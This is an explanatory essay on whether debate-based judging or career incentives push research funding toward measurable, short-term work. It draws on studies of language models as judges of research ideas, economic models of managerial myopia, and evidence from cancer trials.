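As for machine learning, we can't observe how it would have progressed with the same computers but no leaderboards. Donoho himself estimates that the world's computing capacity grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones arrived, and he credits better hardware and organization with a further factor of 1,000. Some of the progress would surely have come from these gains alone. He also warns that contests don't always produce lasting knowledge, because someone can win a close one with a set of random tweaks.

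Another of Donoho's observations is more troubling for this position. The neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and enormous investment in similar systems followed. Donoho points to later work showing that a design easier to explain and far cheaper to run could have done as well, but nobody entered one that year. If he is right, a single contest led to a decade of funding for a direction that may not have been the best available.

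### The Fields medalists' reply

Mathematics ought to be the ideal case for checkable work, because a proof is either valid or not, and software can often confirm which. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

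The medalists explain that the proxy used to work because solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. When a company rushes to announce a proof and moves on to the next problem, the proof can be correct without any of this happening. The worry resembles Goodhart's law, but the declaration contains no evidence that mathematicians already understand less than they did.

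Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he points out that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means of doing so, which makes a solved problem close to the goal itself for them.

Gowers's own experience supports both sides. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a bad problem by Medawar's standard. He failed, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later in class. On the other hand, his research group at Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models have since learned to prove them without the group's insights. Gowers says one of the main motivations for the work has disappeared, although he still finds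 the question valuable.

Two more replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that machine-checked proofs give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medalists about understanding but noted that universities have long judged mathematicians by their publication lists. He said mathematicians should examine the incentives they created before blaming machines for responding to them so efficiently.

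In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, asks what could replace proof as a proxy. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of each idea. He concedes that no software will ever verify one, but readers can ask whether it is clear where each new idea came from, and he thinks the answer is close enough to yes or no to be useful. If that works, conceptual research could have its own checks, and the foundation might ask the theory team to propose some before rejecting the team's research for having none.

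Alignment researchers have a similar dispute about benchmarks, and in both fields much depends on how well the available check tracks what people want. Suppose the early scores and eventual values of ten directions both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. Funding the top scorer then gains, on average, about 1.54 × r standard deviations of value over picking a direction at random. If the correlation is 0.1, the gain is only about 0.15 standard deviations. The correlation was probably high in CASP, where the score measured almost exactly what biologists wanted to know. The medalists fear that it is falling in mathematics. Anyone who wants judges to favor checkable work has to show that directions that do well on early checks in their field also tend to produce the results that matter later.

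## The case that argument overrates bold claims

The case that argument favors measurable work depends on a skeptical judge, who discounts whatever she can't check. A generous judge would accept whatever nobody has refuted, which would make the theory team's proposal easier to defend than the benchmark team's. No critic can show in an hour that a mathematical account of deception will fail. But the benchmark team has promised a first improvement within six months, and a critic can at least ask how its last promise turned out.

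### Claims that nobody can refute

Upside is probably the easiest figure to inflate. In the earlier example, the judge gave direction B a chance of just under 2% of yielding 40 units, and rejected it. If B's advocate had persuaded her that success would be worth 50 units, she would have valued B at 0.99, more than A's 0.9, and picked it. The critic could attack the five doubtful steps in B's plan, but would have no better argument against an upside of 50 than against one of 40.

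Vague claims are also harder to refute. The critic could attack those five steps only because B's advocate had spelled them out. If he had promised only "a new theory of machine belief", she could have called the promise vague but could not have shown it was false. Whether she would win the debate that way depends on who has the burden of proof.

Suppose a short debate proves the benchmark team's main claim 60% of the time, refutes it 30% of the time and leaves it unresolved 10% of the time. For the theory team's main claim, the figures are 2%, 8% and 90%.

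| Judge's rule | Benchmark claim accepted | Theory claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The advocate must prove the claim | 60% | 2% |
| The critic must refute the claim | 70% | 92% |

The choice of rule has little effect on the benchmark team but almost entirely determines how the theory team fares. Neither rule helps the judge tell a good theory from a bad one.

Language models' judgments of research plans depend strongly on how the models are told to treat weak cases. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They removed the results and asked 12 models whether each plan's experiments could properly test its hypothesis. With ordinary instructions, the models approved 91.8% of the plans that ICLR's reviewers had rated sound and 74.0% of those rated unsound. When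 told to assume a plan was weak unless it was clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound plans and 19.9% of the unsound ones.

The gap between the two approval rates was about 18 points before the change and 16 after it. On average, the stricter rule made the models reject far more plans but didn't make them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 plans. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, rejecting 72% of the unsound plans, up from 28%, while still approving 66% of the sound ones.

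ICLR's reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their ratings. But when 12 researchers judged 327 of the plans without results, the models still approved about 65% of those the researchers called unsound. A more serious limitation is that an unsound plan need not be bold. The study shows that models tend to judge proposals too leniently, which would help a badly designed benchmark project as well as an empty theory.

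### Checking ideas against later papers

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, tested whether a model judge can recognize ideas that later research takes up:

1. A Llama model wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them it first read papers from before June 2023, and for the rest it received only the name of the topic.
2. A different model, Qwen3-32B, rated each idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, expected impact and overall quality.
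3. Jiang gathered 27,589 papers from the following 30 months and used software that compares the meaning of texts to find close matches for each idea.
4. Each paper received an impact score of 0.6c + 0.4v, where c is its citation count on a scale from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a top conference and 0 if not. An idea received the score of its best match, or zero if it had none.

The judge rated the two groups of ideas almost equally, with overall averages of 7.44 and 7.40. But 81% of the ideas that drew on earlier papers matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the others. The ideas that drew on earlier papers also had a higher average impact score, 0.297 compared with 0.119.

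Among the ideas that drew on earlier papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to have less impact later (correlation -0.29). The judge's predictions of impact were also negatively correlated with later impact (-0.23), while its feasibility ratings were positively correlated with it (0.25). Among the other ideas, the correlation between judged novelty and later impact was -0.14, which could easily be chance.

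The judge overrated ideas that Jiang describes as "grand but vague". One of them, a game-theoretic framework for alignment in multi-agent systems, scored 8 out of 10 but matched no later paper. A technical proposal for improving image generators scored 7.33 and resembled a real later paper.

The impact score measures how closely an idea resembles work that other people soon published and cited, so it shares the bias in dispute. The theory team could spend five years on its problem, succeed completely and still score zero. If a field neglects speculative directions, speculative ideas will have few later papers to match. A negative correlation could therefore mean that the judge overrates empty ideas, or that it correctly identifies novel ones that the field ignores. Jiang acknowledges that the method may undervalue revolutionary ideas and considers this an acceptable trade-off for measuring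 how well ideas anticipate real trends.

The score also seems to measure mostly whether an idea resembled some conference paper, since the median idea in the better group scored 0.403, barely above the 0.4 that a top-conference paper gets with no citations. In addition, the Llama model's training data ran until December 2023, six months into the period the model was supposed to predict. Jiang's leading example of a success matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023, which the model may already have seen.

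### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A more direct test is to do the research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system the other 24, and reviewers in an earlier study had scored them all as written proposals. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the results.

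| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up scoring lower. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

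Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the written proposals often assumed the method would work. One reviewer called an idea hard to predict but worth accepting at any conference if the experiments succeeded. A judge who reasons this way about directions A and B compares 1 unit with 40 without multiplying by the chance of success, which greatly favors the long shot. These reviewers were human experts, so the problem isn't limited to model judges.

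This can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers presumably made the same assumption about the human ideas, whose scores mostly held up. Perhaps the AI ideas were less likely to work but sounded just as promising. Some also included studies that were too expensive to run. For example, reviewers were excited by a plan to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead. Researchers replaced human studies in this way for six of the AI ideas, but excluding those ideas didn't change the overall result.

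All of these ideas were techniques for prompting language models, chosen because someone could test them within three months. None was a long-term project with a low chance of success. The results are good evidence that expert readers can overrate untested proposals, but they don't show that readers overrate more ambitious proposals to a greater degree.

Work that sounds novel can be narrow rather than grand and vague. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) had models read the background literature of published computer science papers and propose research questions. Model judges rated these questions as highly novel and often preferred them to the questions the papers had addressed. Human experts more often preferred the papers' questions, even though the comparison favored the models by setting the best of five generated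 questions against one real one. The experts objected that many generated questions were too narrow or too closely tied to a single source.

### How models rate novelty

Model judges mostly avoid extreme novelty scores, which suggests that they don't simply favor novelty. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built the RINoBench benchmark from 1,381 ideas in ICLR submissions, with reviewers' novelty scores converted to a 1-to-5 scale. They tested seven models on 277 of the ideas. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers considered not novel at all. Only two of the seven correctly identified any of the 34 ideas in the top category. On a measure that weights the five categories equally, the best model scored 17.2 out of 100.

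*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found much the same tendency to avoid extreme novelty scores in six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, although Gemini 3 Pro occasionally used the extremes. The models often gave the same reasons as human reviewers but still settled on a middling score. The researchers also trained a small classifier on open models to predict the reviewers' scores from a model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. This beat the best alternative method by an average of 22.3%, which suggests that the models represent more about novelty than their ratings show. Even so, the best result was only 25.2 out of 100.

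A judge who prefers middling scores can hurt a bold proposal even while overrating the novelty of dull ones. Suppose the theory team deserves a 5 for novelty and the benchmark team a 2, but the judge gives them a 4 and a 3. The theory team's lead falls from three points to one, and a modest advantage in feasibility for the benchmark team can now outweigh it.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings to hypotheses that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Three model judges rated the same hypotheses. Their ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale and never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale.

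The study also found that models seldom propose null hypotheses, which state that one thing has no effect on another. This doesn't show that models seldom reject hypotheses when they act as judges, because the finding concerns only the ideas they generate. When deciding whether to adopt a hypothesis, the scientists gave its chance of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty, which fits the view that human judges prefer safer work.

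Some models review papers more generously than others. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared ratings of 300 ICLR submissions. Gemini gave generous ratings even to some papers that the conference rejected. The OpenAI and Claude models were closer to human reviewers on rejected papers, but they gave lower scores than human reviewers to papers selected for talks, which are usually the most highly regarded.

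Models may also prefer certain topics. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 life-science journals. Articles about viruses, genes and cells tended to score higher than those about patients, students and surveys. For one model, the word "novel" appeared in 12.0% of the titles and abstracts in the higher-scoring half and 6.1% in the lower-scoring half. The higher-scoring articles may have been better, but one model gave relatively higher scores to virus research and the other to machine learning, so at least one of them must be biased. A survey of patients can be as measurable as an experiment on cells, so this preference could help or hurt a research direction regardless of how measurable it is.

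Small changes in the wording of a judge's instructions can matter more than any of these tendencies. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked six models to pick the more novel of two ideas. One came from a highly rated ICLR paper whose reviewers had praised its originality, and the other from an older Claude model. One version of the instructions included a sentence stating that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without revealing which. Removing that sentence reversed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and cut its accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%. Letting the models look up related papers or reason for longer helped little.

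### Judging without an opponent

Most of these judges scored a text without hearing anyone argue against it. An opponent might have told Jiang's judge that the game-theoretic framework was too broad to test, or reminded Si's reviewers that the method might fail. But an opponent can also attack the many doubtful steps in a risky proposal, so judges could overrate a proposal when they only read it and underrate it after a debate. Debate-based systems such as Co-Scientist may behave quite differently from a model that scores each hypothesis alone.

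Comparing two ideas directly doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In the study by Bao and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research agreed with scientists about which of two hypotheses was more novel 61% of the time when it compared them directly, and 43% of the time when the researchers inferred its choice from separate ratings. But Sinhahajari and colleagues found that direct comparison strengthened the judges' preference for the questions that experts liked less.

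The case for a bias toward measurable work assumes that judges are skeptical, but there is evidence against this. Si's reviewers often assumed that proposals would succeed, and most of the models in SoundnessBench approved plans too readily. However, *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) warns that model judges favor conventional ideas and discard genuinely novel ones. Both descriptions could be accurate for different models and instructions. A foundation could make both errors if it used a lenient model to choose which proposals to debate and then required their advocates to prove every claim. Grand, vague proposals would crowd out better ones at the first stage, and the few good long shots that survived would lose at the second.

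## The case that incentives, not argument, shorten research horizons

Suppose the judge choosing between directions A and B is an executive who expects to change jobs in two years, and B will take five years to show results. B's advocate convinces her that B has a 5% chance of success, so she agrees that B is worth 2.0 units on average and A only 0.9. She may pick A anyway, because A will probably succeed while she is there to take the credit, and B will only use up her budget before she leaves. A longer or fairer debate wouldn't change her mind, since she already agrees that B is worth more.

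People who blame incentives think most short-term bias depends on what earns a decision-maker a bonus or a promotion and how soon her superiors check. In their view, she would choose the short-term project whether she heard a debate, read written proposals or decided alone. This explanation overlaps with the case against argument, because having to justify a choice is also an incentive. But a judge who fears criticism needs reasons she can give on the day she decides, while an executive needs results before she leaves her job.

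Economists call it managerial myopia when managers sacrifice long-term value for early results. Most of their evidence comes from publicly traded companies, whose profits investors check several times a year.

### Inflated earnings that fool nobody

The obvious objection is that investors aren't stupid. If a company raises this year's profit by giving up larger profits later, investors should notice and its share price should fall. The economist Michael Jensen therefore thought that myopia would be a problem only among managers who cared too little about the share price. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that caring about the share price can cause myopia even when investors understand exactly what is going on. His model works as follows:

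1. A company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part. Investors see only the total and use it to predict future earnings, so a higher figure raises the share price.
2. The manager can raise this year's figure at the expense of next year's by skipping worthwhile investments. The more she wants to raise it, the better the investments she has to skip.
3. Investors can't see how much she has skipped.
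4. She cares partly about today's share price, perhaps because she plans to sell some shares or because a takeover might force her to.
5. Investors work out how much a manager in her position would inflate earnings, and subtract that amount.

Suppose a company's underlying earnings are 10 and investors expect its manager to add 1. They read a report of 11 as 10. If she makes every worthwhile investment and reports 10, they read it as 9, and the share price falls. So she skips some worthwhile investments to add the 1, which leaves the company poorer without misleading investors. Both sides would be better off if she stopped inflating earnings and investors stopped subtracting, but investors would then believe a report of 11, and she would be tempted to start again. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

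The model also gives the return that a hidden investment must offer before she will make it. Let r be the return shareholders require, π the fraction of her shares she expects to sell at today's price, and α the weight investors put on this year's earnings when they predict later ones. Her required return h is given by

1 + h = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r).

If she sells no shares, h equals r and she makes the right investments. If r is 10%, α is 0.5 and she expects to sell just 2% of her shares, h is about 23%. She would then reject a project returning 20%, although her shareholders would want it.

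Investors can easily see some investment, such as a new factory, but other investment is hidden. Stein's examples are extra service for clients and low prices that win customers for later. Company accounts usually list total research spending, so investors can see a large cut. They would have more trouble noticing if a company kept the total the same but moved money from a theory team to a benchmark team whose work would sell sooner. If Stein is right, the choice of research direction may be easier to distort than the size of the research budget.

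Stein also describes a company where accounting rules seem to have mattered. In 1980 the semiconductor maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to invest in small high-technology firms, and by the end of 1984 it had put more than $28 million into over a dozen of them. Their losses first appeared in Analog's own income statement in 1985, because of a new accounting standard. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984 but $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's in-house research budget kept growing. The new standard didn't make the small firms any less promising. Still, this is a single company, and it may have had other reasons to invest less.

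### Rewards for the work that someone can measure

The manager in Stein's model distorts her investments to impress outsiders. In a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, the distortion starts with an employer trying to reward good work. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

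In the model, an employee divides her effort between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. Effort on one task makes effort on the rest harder, because her time and energy are limited. She will do some work without a bonus, since most people don't mind a certain amount of work. If her pay doesn't depend on how she divides that work, she loses nothing by dividing it the way her employer asks.

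Suppose a researcher is content to work 40 hours a week. Her employer wants both benchmark work, which it can measure, and theory, which it can't. Each kind of work is worth 100 times the square root of the weekly hours she spends on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. On a flat salary, she spends 20 hours on each, as her employer asked, and produces about 894 units of value. The employer then offers a bonus for benchmark results. She now works 45 hours, all on benchmarks, and produces only about 671 units, even though the employer is paying her more.

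Real researchers wouldn't usually drop theory altogether, because they care about it or want a reputation for it. But the harm from even a partial shift away from theory can outweigh the benefit of the extra effort. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best with weak bonuses or none at all, even for the task it can measure perfectly. Another remedy is to split the jobs, so that one person does the measurable work for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary.

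Stein reached a similar conclusion about whole companies. Investors learn little about a biotechnology firm's future from its current earnings, so its managers have little reason to inflate them. If a mature company buys the firm, it may divert the firm's research money to raise its own current earnings. The two companies might therefore do better apart, even if the mature company has plenty of cash and the biotechnology firm needs it.

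Aghion and Stein (2008) applied the multitask model to a company's choice between sales growth and profit margins. Investors can shift their emphasis between the two, and the company can shift its strategy. The task a manager is measured on therefore need not be short-term. If investors reward growth, she may neglect this year's profit.

The model can apply to judges as well as researchers. A foundation officer whose annual review counts the projects that met their milestones has a reason to fund the benchmark team, however good the debate was. A larger bonus for met milestones would strengthen that reason.

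### Cuts to company research budgets

*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) cites a survey, published by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal in 2005, in which about 90% of American managers reported pressure to meet short-term profit targets. Almost half said they would reject a project worth more than it cost if taking it meant missing the profit that Wall Street analysts had forecast. But managers may not do what they say they would, and they may blame Wall Street for decisions they would have made anyway.

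In 1998, Brian Bushee studied the research budgets of companies facing a fall in earnings small enough to reverse by cutting research. Companies were less likely to make the cut when institutions such as pension funds owned a lot of their stock, but more likely when a large proportion of their owners were institutions that traded frequently and followed recent price movements. So being watched by large investors doesn't necessarily shorten a manager's horizon, and may lengthen it if those investors keep their shares.

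Terry compared companies that just met analysts' forecasts with companies that just missed them. His data covered about 1,500 American companies from 1990 to 2018. If luck alone decided which side of the forecast a company landed on, about as many should just miss as just meet, and the two groups should look alike. In fact, profits cluster at or just above the forecast, and the groups differ:

| Companies that just met forecasts, compared with those that just missed | Difference |
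|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 percentage points lower |
| Growth in sales, general and administrative spending | 3.5 points lower |
| Growth in spending on buildings and equipment | No clear difference |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
| Pay of chief executives and finance chiefs | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that these executives left within a year | 2.8 points lower |

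American accounting rules help explain the pattern. A company subtracts research spending from its profit immediately but spreads the cost of a building over many years, so cutting research raises this year's profit more than canceling a building of the same cost. Research is also easy to cut quickly. About 40% of company research budgets in 2008 went to materials, equipment and facilities, and a company can delay buying supplies without firing anyone. The lower growth in patents suggests that at least some of the cuts were real rather than just creative accounting.

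Terry warns that these differences don't show the effect of meeting a forecast. Healthy companies can more easily withstand a small research cut, so they may be overrepresented among those that just met their targets. The comparison also covers how much companies spend on research, not which directions they choose, and a company could cut its speculative and measurable work by the same percentage.

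Terry argues that boards tolerate the pressure to meet forecasts because it keeps managers from spending more on research than shareholders want. Managers are inclined to overspend because research brings them prestige and a bigger organization. He estimates that the pressure raises the average company's value by a little over 1%, but slows the economy's growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year because companies do less research that others could learn from. Similarly, a foundation's officers might fund their favorite projects if they were freed from all short-term checks.

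### Cancer trials and surrogate endpoints

Cancer research offers better evidence about research directions. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer with it, which takes longer when patients would live a long time without it. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early cancer.

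Budish and colleagues matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 groups of patients, defined by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom survived five years. Just over 6,000 were for patients with cancer in one place, about 70% of whom survived that long. About 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients did not remove the pattern.

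The researchers checked whether early cancers offer fewer scientific opportunities by looking at cancers where regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival. For leukemia, doctors can count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether the disease is in remission, so researchers need not wait for patients to die.

Surrogate endpoints seem to have made companies more willing to study patients expected to live longer, rather than drawing companies toward quick projects. Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and blood cancers with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers with poor survival had about as many trials as other cancers with poor survival, which suggests that blood cancers aren't just easier to study. Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed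 in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long wait for results in trials of other cancers.

A surrogate endpoint is a proxy, and here it worked because remission closely tracks survival. The theory team would benefit from a similar proxy, such as an early test that reliably predicted whether a definition of machine belief would prove useful. An executive with two years left in her job could then fund the team and still have results to report before she leaves. If the test were unreliable, the team could score better on it without producing more useful definitions, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes.

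A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before trials begin. A 3-year trial therefore leaves at most 17 years of protected sales, and an 18-year trial leaves at most 2, so even a company with perfectly patient owners would avoid the longer trial. The shortage of long trials therefore doesn't show that managers are shortsighted, and Budish and colleagues say that their results can't separate the effect of patents from that of managerial myopia. Either way, the shortage comes from what companies expect to earn, and we can explain it without assuming that advocates of early treatment argued badly.

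### Doubts about managerial myopia

The popular complaint goes well beyond this evidence. *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (Roe, 2018) describes a widespread claim that the stock market is crippling the American economy by making companies give up research, cut capital spending and buy back their own shares.

One reason for doubt is that investors can profit from a project before it pays off. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that if a company makes a good long-term investment, its share price should rise once people hear about it, so even someone who sells the next day profits. This reasoning assumes that people hear about the investment, which they can't in Stein's model, and that prices follow real prospects. The paper also examines what happens when prices don't.

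Investors can value speculative start-ups highly and still put pressure on the research budgets of mature companies. In the 1980s they paid high prices for shares in biotechnology start-ups such as Genentech that spent heavily on research and lost money. This seems to be stronger evidence against myopia, but Stein replies that nobody uses a start-up's current earnings to predict its future, so its α in the formula is low. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other figures stay the same, the manager's required return falls from 23% to about 14%. An investor told Stein that analysts of such companies joke that they don't worry about current earnings until those earnings turn positive.

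Share prices also tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which Jensen took as evidence that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein replied that a manager who sets too high a bar for investment announces only very good projects, so investors should be especially pleased. His reply is logically sound, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a rise in the share price fits both views. Stein warned that direct tests of myopia would be difficult, since managers are most likely to sacrifice investments that don't appear in the accounts.

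The economist Steven Kaplan argued in 2018 that if American companies had been underinvesting since the 1980s, as critics had claimed for decades, their profits should be poor by now. Instead, profits were close to record levels. This is good evidence against the claim that short-termism is ruining companies, but weaker evidence against Terry's estimate, in which the pressure makes companies slightly more valuable and everyone else bears the loss. A loss of 0.05 percentage points of annual growth would not be noticeable in corporate profits.

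Surveys described in *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* found that companies demand higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital would justify. Stein's model predicts this. The view that judging projects by argument shortens horizons predicts it too, since a skeptical executive who has heard many inflated proposals might demand higher returns from all of them. Evidence that companies reject good long-term projects is therefore often not enough to tell whether incentives or argument is the cause.

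### The dispute over quarterly reports

A change in US reporting rules could provide a further test. American public companies have had to report quarterly since 1970 (Accounting Today, *SEC semiannual reporting proposal clears White House review*). President Trump called for an end to the requirement in September 2025 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*). On May 5, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a proposal, *Semiannual Reporting*, that would let companies file one six-month report instead of their quarterly ones. The new report would contain the same kinds of information as the quarterly ones (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*).

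The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to "let the market decide" how often companies report. In Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins* (2026), he says semiannual reporting has caused no great trouble in the United Kingdom. Investor groups mostly disagree. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) opposes the change on behalf of funds with about $5.2 trillion in assets. The CFA Institute and two other professional bodies warn that it would widen information gaps and raise costs, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026). MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that, as of August 8, 99.5% of the more than 170,000 original comment letters tracked by an Ohio State University professor opposed the proposal.

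The proposal was still not a rule in late November 2026, and the commissioners must vote again before it can become one. On November 24, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented a group of Wharton professors' view that the SEC overstates the proposal's benefits and understates its harms.

Even if the SEC adopts the rule, it may do little for long-term research. Terry found research cuts linked to forecasts of annual profit, and companies would still have to report annual profit. The rule would also be optional, so companies that switched might already differ from those that didn't. If they then did more long-term research, it would be hard to tell whether the new schedule was the reason.

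### Telling incentives from argument

If incentives alone explain the bias, it should vanish when evaluators have nothing to lose in the short term, but if judging by argument also causes it, it should remain. In the earlier example of a foundation with twenty directions, the judge had no career to protect and still funded a measurable direction about 999 times in 1,000.

An experimenter could test whether incentives or argument shorten research horizons by using invented projects whose odds are known in advance. She would randomly assign judges to receive either a flat fee or pay based on first-year results. Within each group, some judges would hear a debate between advocates who know the odds, and the others would read the odds.

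| | Judges paid by first-year results | Judges paid a flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Hear a debate | Both explanations predict a bias | Only the argument explanation predicts a bias |
| Read the odds | Only the incentive explanation predicts a bias | Neither predicts a bias |

The cancer data allow a rough comparison between public and private funders, because public funders don't need to sell a drug before its patent expires. For each 10-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 8.6%, and the number of privately funded trials fell by 4.4 percentage points more. Commercial incentives therefore seem to explain about a third of the decline in private trials. The sponsor was unknown for roughly half of all trials, but this would distort the comparison only if whether the sponsor was recorded was related to survival.

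The remaining two-thirds may not be bias, since even a funder who cares only about patients should prefer a trial that helps them sooner, all else being equal. Public funders also face short-term pressures, because their officials have budgets to defend and the scientists they fund need publications to get their next job. Some governments have tied university funding to metrics, and some funders have offered scientists longer-term rewards, so researchers can study what happens when incentives change but panels still judge proposals by argument.

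AI judges could make the comparison cleaner, because a model has no bonus or future job at stake. If a model still chose the benchmark team after a debate, career incentives of its own could not explain the choice. The preference might still come from text written by people who had such incentives, or from training that rewarded verdicts its developers could check quickly. An experimenter would therefore also need to test which project the same model chose when given the odds without a debate.

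## Do expert reviewers mark down novel proposals?

Expert grant reviewers judge a written plan before there are any results, much as the foundation has to judge its two applicants. Some funders have let researchers experiment on their reviewers or study years of past decisions. Most of the evidence is about novelty, but the theory team's main handicap is that its work is slow and hard to check.

### How researchers measure novelty

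Most measures of novelty are based on the assumption that new knowledge comes from combining existing ideas in unusual ways. Some researchers call a paper novel if it cites a pair of journals that no earlier paper cited together. Others compare how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance, as Ke, Pan and Mao explain in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025). Medical researchers can use pairs of the standard keywords that librarians assign to papers. A proposal with 12 keywords contains 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If 13 of those pairs have never appeared in a published paper, the proposal's novelty is 13/66, or about 20%.

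Anyone can calculate this figure on the day a proposal arrives, whereas citations take years to accumulate. But the keyword measure misses ideas that need words that don't exist yet. It could also miss the theory team, since many papers already mention both neural networks and belief.

Novelty is also different from a long horizon. The benchmark team could make its proposal very novel by borrowing a method from geology, and still report results in six months. A study that follows smokers for 30 years with standard methods has a long horizon but little novelty.

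Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, describe a study in which Wang and colleagues found that novel published papers were more likely than others to become highly cited, but also more likely to attract few or no citations. Those that became highly cited took longer to do so. Novel work therefore seems riskier, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for long shots. It is a worse stand-in for work with a long horizon, because readers can be slow to appreciate research that took little time to do.

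### A penalty at Harvard

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment in a real competition at Harvard Medical School. The school asked for ideas about a hormone-related disease and offered $2,500 for each of the 12 best. It received 150 proposals, which averaged about six pages. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 faculty members from the school, which produced 2,130 ratings. The reviewers worked alone, without knowing who had written each proposal, and rated its likely impact from 1 to 10.

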